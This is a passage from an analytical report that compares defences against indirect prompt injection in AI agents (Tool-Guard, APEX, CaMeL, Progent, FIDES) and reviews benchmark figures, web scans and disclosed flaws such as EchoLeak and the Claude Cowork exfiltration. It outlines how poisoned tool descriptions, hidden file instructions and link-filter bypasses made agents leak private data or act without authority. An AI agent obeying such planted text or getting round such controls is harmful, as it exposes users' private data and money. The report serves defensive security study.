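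They altered about 40% of the tools in AgentDojo, mostly ones that are rarely used, and tested five existing defences with GPT-4o. The attack still succeeded fairly often against all of them, including Progent and DRIFT, another system that derives rules from the user's task. For those two, the tool descriptions also contained text to mislead the model that writes the rules. Progent's solver offers little help because it compares new rules with older ones, and the attacker can influence the first set.

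The paper's own defence, Tool-Guard, has a language model check two things before each call: whether the call fits the user's request and the calls so far, and whether the arguments come from the request or from earlier tool results. Neither check includes the tool descriptions.

If a call fails, Tool-Guard puts the tool on a separate list and plans the step again, once with each list. In the example, the email tool moves to the separate list. Both tools remain usable, but the planner no longer has an email tool available when it reads the tracker's description.

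With GPT-4o-mini, the poisoned descriptions succeeded in 10.3% of AgentDojo's 97 tasks without a defence and in none with Tool-Guard. Shi, Wang and colleagues then gave the attacker details of the defence and used PAIR and TAP, the two older jailbreak methods, to revise the descriptions. PAIR succeeded 2.1% of the time, which matches two tasks in 97, and TAP never did. With zero successes in 97 tasks, the true success rate could still be as high as about 4%.

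The checks provide most of the protection, and the separate lists keep the agent useful. In a test with GPT-4o, attacks succeeded 2.1% of the time with or without the lists, but the agent completed 58.8% of its tasks under attack with the lists and only 26.8% without them.

Tool-Guard still relies on a model's judgement, and its second check reads earlier tool results. An attacker who runs an MCP server may control both those results and the tool's description, but the adaptive tests changed only descriptions. Tasks took about 3.7 times as long with Tool-Guard, compared with 1.2 times with Progent.

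### Testing the designs on one model

The developers' own results are hard to compare because they come from different models and attacks. *APEX* (2026) describes tests of several designs with one 2026 model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and introduces a new design.

APEX first turns the user's request into a *contract*, which lists the permitted actions and the source of each argument. For a request to refund the latest order, the contract might contain three linked clauses: get the customer's orders, choose the latest one, and refund it to the account on that order. Before the refund, the software traces each argument back to the tool results that could have produced it. An account number from a product review matches no clause, so the software rejects the call.

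As a second check, the software replaces some details that the task doesn't need, such as the account number in the review, with decoy codes. If a decoy code appears in a tool call, the agent has used information that the contract doesn't allow. APEX can then hand the remaining work to a new agent that hasn't read the hostile text.

The table shows results for five of the set-ups. In the ASB tests, the attacker adds malicious tools to the agent's list and plants instructions to use them.

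| Defence | AgentDojo, attacks | AgentDojo, ordinary tasks | ASB, attacks | ASB, ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.0% | 88.7% | 59.8% | 88.2% |
| Spotlighting | 0.2% | 94.8% | 51.1% | 92.2% |
| CaMeL | 1.1% | 76.3% | 13.8% | 88.2% |
| Progent | 0.6% | 87.6% | 14.3% | 52.9% |
| APEX | 0.0% | 86.6% | 0.0% | 90.2% |

The AgentDojo results do little to show which design is safer. Spotlighting, which only marks untrusted text, let through one attack in 629, fewer than CaMeL or Progent. Yet Nasr and colleagues' search attack beat Spotlighting 99% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro. AgentDojo's fixed attacks are apparently too weak against a recent model to distinguish a strong defence from a fragile one, so a near-zero attack success rate there is poor evidence that any of these systems is secure.

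ASB separates the defenses better, but the set-up affected two of the results. The tests counted every request for human approval as a refusal, which may explain why Progent completed so few ordinary tasks. CaMeL had no policy for ASB, so APEX's developers wrote one from the agents' roles and the tools' names and descriptions.

They also tested attacks that adapted to each defence separately. On 400 ASB cases, an attacking model rewrote the planted instruction for up to four rounds, using feedback from the defended agent. Attack success rose from 41.0% to 86.3% with no defence and from 10.8% to 26.3% with CaMeL, but stayed at zero with APEX. The increase for CaMeL is hard to explain if its plan doesn't depend on tool results, so the substitute policy or another part of the set-up may be partly responsible.

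APEX also kept attack success at 0% against two other adaptive attacks, on MCP tools and on *skills*, which are packages of instructions and small programs that an agent can load. But these attacks also had small budgets. Nasr and colleagues' search attack typically needed more than four tries even against an undefended agent, so four rounds are too few to tell what a patient attacker could do.

APEX's developers make a stronger argument than the test results by proving that the first check rejects every unauthorised action, provided that the contract matches what the user wanted and the records of tool calls are accurate. When several results could satisfy a clause, a language model also has to choose correctly, so some of the protection still depends on a model's judgement.

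### Adapting to the policy

An attacker can keep rewording a request until the model accepts it, but rewording cannot redirect a refund if the refund service pays only the card used for the purchase. The attacker has to choose another goal that the rules allow, such as a refund to their own card for a kettle that isn't faulty.

Most of these tests didn't give attackers that choice. In APEX's ASB test, for instance, the attacker could rewrite the instruction but not the malicious tool or the goal. Shi, He and colleagues tried three adaptive attacks on Progent, including planted requests for the rule-writing model to permit the attacker's tools. They report only a marginal rise in attack success, even with automatic approval. These attacks test whether an attacker can corrupt the rules, but not whether they can do harm within them. Shi, He and colleagues also left out two AgentDojo attacks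 that steer the agent to a different hotel, because booking a hotel is within the task's permissions. A real attacker would have good reason to pursue such a goal.

Choi and colleagues came closer to testing such an attacker, because their forged data leads the agent to take permitted actions for false reasons. The attack still worked more than a fifth of the time against Progent and ordinary CaMeL. Only CaMeL's strict version stopped it, but that version made the agent much worse at ordinary tasks. APEX's contract might stop some forgeries, because it requires each argument to come from a particular source, but a false value from the right source would still pass. Its developers explicitly exclude cases in which the user has authorised both the action and the information behind it. Their example is a reply to an email thread where the attacker controls only the reply's content.

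A malicious user can also learn the rules by getting the agent to attempt forbidden calls. Progent tells the agent why it blocked a call, and the agent may repeat the reason in the chat. Knowing a rule doesn't let the attacker break it, but it shows which actions are still allowed.

### Harmful sequences and malicious customers

Permitted calls can also do harm in combination, as in STAC's attacks. *APEX* tests this on SCR-Bench, where each skill looks harmless alone. In one group of 150 cases, one skill finds a target and another takes a harmful action on it. Attacks succeeded 61.3% of the time with Progent and 60.0% with no defence. In a second group of 401 cases, a favourable security assessment leads the agent to install something harmful, and Progent stopped none of the attacks.

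Progent checks each call separately, so these failures are unsurprising. Costa and colleagues note that software could keep a labelled history and apply rules to the whole sequence of calls. No attack succeeded against APEX in either group, presumably because its contract links each action to the user's request and to the data that may influence it.

That link doesn't help if the user is the attacker. Progent, FIDES and APEX all trust the user's request, which suits an office assistant whose user owns the mailbox, but in the shop the user may be a fraudster. If a model writes permissions from a request to change an account's email address and send a gift card to the new address, it may permit both calls.

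Progent partly addresses this by letting the operator write fixed rules by hand that override the generated ones. For example, the shop could forbid the agent to change email addresses. If customers need that service, the gift card system could refuse to send anything to an address that changed in the past week. It can check the date of the change in its own records, so the decision doesn't depend on what the customer told the agent or which tools the agent called beforehand.

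### Who writes the rules, and who approves the exceptions?

All of these rules take work to write. FIDES needs labels for its data sources, and CaMeL needs a policy for each new set of tools. Progent's generated rules save much of this work but miss some attacks. On ASB, Shi, He and colleagues reduced attack success to zero with handwritten rules and to 3.9% with generated ones. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools. The researchers doubt that even a person could identify these tools without knowing in advance which ones to trust.

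Asking the user to approve each risky action makes them responsible for checking it. Costa and colleagues warn of confirmation fatigue, in which people see so many requests that they stop reading them. Progent reduces the number of requests because only rule expansions need approval, and these made up just 6% of rule updates in AgentDojo. At that rate, an agent that makes 200 updates a day would still ask 12 times. Nearly all of those requests would be legitimate, so the user would soon learn to approve them without reading.

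Fewer approval requests also don't help if the user can't tell what they are approving, as happened with Choi and colleagues' forged facts. The approval screen should take the recipient and amount directly from the tool call, not from the agent's explanation. A system that tracks origins could add that the address came from meeting notes and show who last edited them, which would give the user a reason to check more carefully.

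Stricter limits can also cause legitimate tasks to fail. In APEX's comparison, CaMeL completed 76.3% of ordinary AgentDojo tasks, against 88.7% with no defence. With APEX, the agent didn't finish the user's task in 813 of 5,486 attacked runs. In 597 of these, the software had blocked nothing the task needed. In 218, the first check had wrongly blocked legitimate work, and in 34 the contract was wrong. Some runs fall into more than one category.

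The APEX paper acknowledges that a contract can't fully cover a request to carry out the to-do list in an email, which is the task in Progent's example. Progent can do it, but only by expanding the agent's permissions after the agent has read the email. An operator who wants an assistant to follow instructions in documents therefore has to accept more approval requests or more risk. The shop has an easier choice because most of its customers want a refund, a delivery date or a change of address, and it can write the permissions for those tasks in advance.

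## How have deployed products and the newest models fared?

Researchers tested most of these defences on simulated banks, offices and mailboxes. Evidence about real products comes from flaws that people have found in them, scans for hostile text on the web, and tests that developers publish with new models. A flaw proves that an attack is possible, and hostile text proves that somebody has tried one, but neither gives a success rate. Developers' tests do give success rates, but only for the attacks and conditions the developers chose.

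### One email to Copilot

In June 2025, the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches its user's email and files. An outsider could steal private data by sending the user one email. The user only had to ask Copilot a question on a related topic, without clicking on anything. The attack had to get past a control at each stage.

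| Stage | Control | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| The email arrives | A classifier that looks for injected instructions | The text read like advice to the human recipient |
| Copilot retrieves the email to answer a question | Separation of outside text from private files | Both went into the same input |
| Copilot puts private data into a web address in its answer | A filter that removes outside links | The filter missed one way of writing a link |
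| The user's browser loads that address as an image | A list of sites the page may contact | A Microsoft service on the list passed the request on to the attacker |

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and reported that it had affected no customers.

The attacker got no feedback from the victim, but anyone with a Copilot account could test the attack there first and send the victim only the finished email. Like many filters in earlier tests, the link filter recognised only the kinds of link its designers had expected. An information-flow rule like the one in FIDES wouldn't depend on how the link was written. If the software enforcing the rule treated loading an image as sending data, it would block requests to any address whose owner isn't allowed to read the private files.

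### Two flaws from 2026

PromptArmor, another security company, found a way to steal data from Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. SuperAlign, an AI security blog, describes the attack in outline:

1. The user gives the agent a harmless-looking file that contains hidden instructions.
2. The agent follows them and collects private data.
3. The agent sends the data out through an API address that its sandbox allows.

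The attack worked on several Claude models, and the user didn't have to approve anything. The list of allowed addresses failed to stop it. Such a list works only if an attacker can't collect data at any address on it, but a service may receive data for all its customers at the same address. A stricter control would also check whose account receives the data.

The second flaw let another browser extension trigger tasks in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, without any hostile text. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, describes Manifold Security's research on it. The assistant starts any of nine built-in tasks when the user clicks, but it didn't check whether a person had made the click. An extension could forge a click and make Claude read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and calendar. Manifold rated the flaw as high severity, or critical if the user had turned on a mode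 that lets Claude act without asking.

The attacker first has to get a malicious extension into the victim's browser. The model then carries out a task its developer wrote, in response to a request that appears to come from the user, so better training against prompt injection wouldn't help. Ordinary code can fix this by checking whether a click came from a person or a program, which browsers record. The fake button that Choi and colleagues used on the same product is harder to fix because the model misread the page.

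### What turns up on the public web

In April 2026, Google published the results of a search for prompt injections on real websites. Its researchers used Common Crawl, a public archive that adds snapshots of 2 to 3 billion pages each month. They searched for known phrases, had Gemini judge whether each match was out of place on its page, and then checked the results by hand.

Most of the injections Google's researchers found were pranks, attempts to promote a business, instructions for AI summaries or attempts to keep AI agents away. One site sent agents to a page that never finishes loading. A small number of injections were attempts to steal data, and some contained commands to delete the user's files. The researchers considered these attempts crude and found no significant use of the advanced methods that security researchers had published in 2025.

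The malicious group grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no absolute numbers. It also doesn't say whether it counted pages or sites, which matters because one site owner can put the same text on hundreds of pages.

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion addresses from the October 2025 archive for 3,963 phrases. They found 27,860 matches and, after checking them, confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. The other 57% of matches were harmless, often because the page was discussing prompt injection. A phrase-based filter would have the same problem with false alarms.

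They also worked out who had put each text there.

| Who added the text | Injections | Pages | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The site's operator | 9,731 | 7,491 | 179 |
| Outside contributors, such as job advertisers | 2,124 | 2,058 | 25 |
| Users, in comments and posts | 220 | 127 | 81 |

A hostile review in the shop would belong in the last row, which accounts for under 2% of the injections. Site operators wrote most of the rest for machines that visit their own sites. Many wanted to protect their content or identify AI visitors, and the most common text is only a request for a model to give random numbers.

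Few of these texts would work. Khodayari and colleagues ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised pages containing them. Smaller models that received the page as plain text followed the instruction most often, in at most 8% of trials. When the input kept the page's structure, the rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%. The models only had to write a summary, so the trials don't show what an agent with tools would do.

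### Who is behind the attacks?

Security companies describe the same activity in more alarming terms. Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* presents live examples that Forcepoint found. One gives an agent complete instructions for a $5,000 PayPal payment, another tries to delete what looks like a backup folder, and a third asks for an API key. Others are less serious. One makes the agent write a poem about corn, and in another, a site owner asks for summaries that credit them and repeatedly mention cows.

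Sewani calls the payment example a weapon ready for immediate use. But the evidence for all ten examples is the text on the page, and he doesn't identify an agent that obeyed it or a person who lost money. Forcepoint also sells a product that blocks such pages.

He argues that the same wording on several sites suggests organised tools rather than isolated experiments. Copying could explain much of this repetition, since Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of their cases. One template appeared on 1,018 hosts, about once on each, which looks like shared software or a copied setting, but it is only an instruction to repeat a fixed string indefinitely. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* compares the Google and Forcepoint findings and concludes that neither team found evidence of sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

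The searches could easily have missed such a campaign. All three relied on known phrases, while many of the texts that worked for Nasr and colleagues read like routine office notes. A public archive also excludes email, shared documents and pages behind a login, where a targeted attacker would be more likely to plant an injection. The searches are good evidence that crude injections are rare and mostly harmless, but they provide little evidence about careful ones.

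Other reports suggest that criminals are becoming more interested in indirect prompt injection. According to VPNCentral's *Indirect prompt injection attacks are no longer theoretical*, the research group Unit 42 documented 22 techniques in March 2026, including what it believes is the first observed use of hidden instructions to get an advertisement past an AI reviewer. That attacker clearly stood to profit and could presumably resubmit a rejected advertisement. In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools to attack AI agents this way. Google also expects more and better attacks, because agents can now do more for whoever controls them and attackers can automate their own work with agents.

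### Fifteen tries at Claude Opus 5

Developers' tests can show how the newest models handle stronger attacks than these. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, it published results from a new benchmark for indirect prompt injection. Anthropic developed the benchmark with the security company Gray Swan, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to TechFeed, a Japanese technology news site. The benchmark includes 1,130 attacks and 28 scenarios, which cover coding, tool use and control of a computer screen.

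These are the attack success rates that Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes from Anthropic.

| Model | One attempt | Within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | | 20.8% |

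An attacker who got 15 tries was ten times as likely to succeed against GPT-5.6 Sol as against Opus 5. The gap is too large to dismiss, but Anthropic helped design the test and published the comparison between its own model and its competitors'. The two government institutes helped develop the benchmark, but that doesn't mean they checked these results.

The 15 attempts also seem to test repeated attacks more than an attacker's ability to learn from failures, because they draw on a prepared collection. Opus 4.8's rate was 0.5% for one attempt and 5.5% for 15. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the rate for 15 would have been about 7%, so the successes were probably concentrated in certain scenarios. An attacker who studied Opus 5's responses and revised the text might do better than 2.0%.

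A rate of 0.2% is very good for an operator who faces only careless attackers. If ten of the shop's tool results were poisoned each week, as in the earlier example, an agent running on Opus 5 would follow about one a year, assuming the attacks were like those in the benchmark. The rate is less reassuring against a determined attacker with a valuable target.

The table doesn't include more recent models. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists new releases that month from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Claude Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 Neon and GPT-6.2 Astra. Results like these can go out of date quickly, as the differences between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 show. But a new version doesn't always do better, since GPT-5.6 Sol scored nearly the same as GPT-5.5.

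### What the older competition showed

The new benchmark replaced Agent Red Teaming, on which Claude models had almost reached the best possible score. Agent Red Teaming grew out of a public competition that Gray Swan held in spring 2025 with support from the UK institute. Participants made 1.8 million attempts against 22 agents, and more than 60,000 (roughly 3%) succeeded. As in the competition that Nasr and colleagues ran, most attempts failed, but participants who could keep trying still found thousands of working attacks.

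In Gray Swan's tests of Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, attacks succeeded much more often when attackers had more attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates of 4.7% for one very strong attack, 33.6% for ten attempts and 63% for 100. Rates against competitors such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 reached 92%.

In more than a third of the cases, all 100 attempts failed, so here too the successes were concentrated in certain situations. These figures aren't comparable to Opus 5's 2.0%, because the attacks and the number of attempts differ. The table above also doesn't show how Opus 5 would do after 100 attempts.

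### The same model in different products

Attack success rates can differ greatly between products built on the same model. Anthropic's February 2026 tests of Claude Opus 4.6 measured coding and screen control separately. The tests used Shade, a Gray Swan program that revises its attacks as it learns what works on the target. The table combines figures from VentureBeat and, for Opus 4.5, from CoderLegion's *Hardening the Agentic Perimeter*.

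| Model and task | Product safeguards | One attempt | 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, coding | Off | 0.7% | 17.5% |
| Opus 4.5, coding with extended thinking | Off | 0.3% | 10.0% |
| Opus 4.6, coding | Off | 0% | 0% |
| Opus 4.6, screen control with extended thinking | Off | 17.8% | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6, screen control with extended thinking | On | | 57.1% |

Opus 4.6 appeared immune in the coding test, but the attacker usually succeeded when the same model controlled a screen. A test that resembles the operator's own product is therefore more useful for choosing a model. The shop's agent reads order records and calls a few fixed tools, so neither result predicts its risk well.

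Anthropic's safeguards around the model lowered the attack success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%, which is still more than half.

Opus 5 did much better in a browser. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in any of 129 scenarios. The headline overstates the evidence. Zero successes in 129 cases is compatible with a true success rate of almost 3%, even if real attacks resemble the tested ones, and attackers will look for situations the test didn't include. EchoLeak and the forged click in Claude for Chrome also exploited the software around the model, which a test of the model's behaviour may not cover.

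Other developers don't claim to have solved the problem. OpenAI said in December 2025 that a complete solution may never exist, according to The Decoder. Writing for Google, Gavish (2026) says in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that this isn't a problem you solve and move on from.

### Outsiders and malicious users again

A model can get better at resisting prompt injection without getting better at refusing malicious requests from its own user. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test. But when tested as a coding and screen-control agent without the usual product safeguards, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model Anthropic evaluated. It also helped most often with legitimate security work,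 so both results may come from a general willingness to help. Anthropic adds that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

For the shop, this means a good prompt injection score covers attacks through the courier's note but not those by a fraudster in the chat window, so the refund system's own checks still have to stop the fraudster.

### Eight frameworks on one model

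Companies often build agents with a framework, which is ready-made software for planning, memory and tool calls. In *Agent-Fence*, a study for a 2026 symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), Puppala, Hossain and colleagues varied the framework but ran all eight agents on the same 2024 model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The agents worked through 91 research questions, and each had to plan, find sources, answer and respond to follow-up questions.

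Puppala and colleagues tested 14 kinds of attack. The attacker used only normal channels, such as messages, retrieved text and tool results, and increased the pressure over many turns of one conversation. They counted a *security break* when the agent's records showed that it had made a forbidden or unsafe tool call, obeyed someone without authority, saved hostile instructions or changed its goal. A wrong answer counted only if the records linked it to the attack. These are the average break rates across the kinds of attack that applied to each framework.

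| Framework | Mean break rate |
|---|---|
| AutoGPT | 0.51 |
| CrewAI | 0.48 |
| BabyAGI | 0.45 |
| OpenDevin | 0.42 |
| Deep-Researcher | 0.39 |
| Open-Researcher | 0.36 |
| LlamaIndex | 0.34 |
| LangGraph | 0.29 |

Frameworks that gave the agent more tools, allowed more retries or had weaker separation between planning, memory and tools tended to do worse. The most successful attack was *denial of wallet*, in which the attacker makes the agent run up costs, with an average success rate of 0.62. Authorisation confusion, in which the agent acts for someone who lacks the authority, was second at 0.54, and retrieval poisoning was third at 0.47. Puppala and colleagues report rates below 0.20 for ordinary direct and indirect prompt injection.

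Some of these numbers conflict with others in the same paper. A separate table marks all eight frameworks as exposed to direct injection, which requires a break rate of at least 0.30, so the average should also be at least 0.30, not below 0.20. For authorisation confusion, the average seems too high. Only CrewAI is marked as exposed, and if the other seven frameworks were all below 0.30, the average could be no higher than about 0.39, not 0.54. The order of the frameworks is therefore weak grounds for choosing one, and Puppala and colleagues say they aim to compare designs rather than rank products. The rates would probably also change with a newer model, although the order stayed similar when they repeated some of the tests with a second model.

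They also changed one part of an agent at a time. Stopping two of the agents from saving to long-term memory reduced breaks from retrieval poisoning and manipulated plans by up to 35%. Removing retries made denial-of-wallet attacks much less successful. Looser settings raised break rates, from 0.22 to 0.49 for attacks that abuse code execution.

An operator can make these changes without replacing the model or the framework. The shop's agent could look up a customer's past refunds in the order system instead of saving its own notes about them. It could also stop after a few failed tool calls and pass the customer to an employee.
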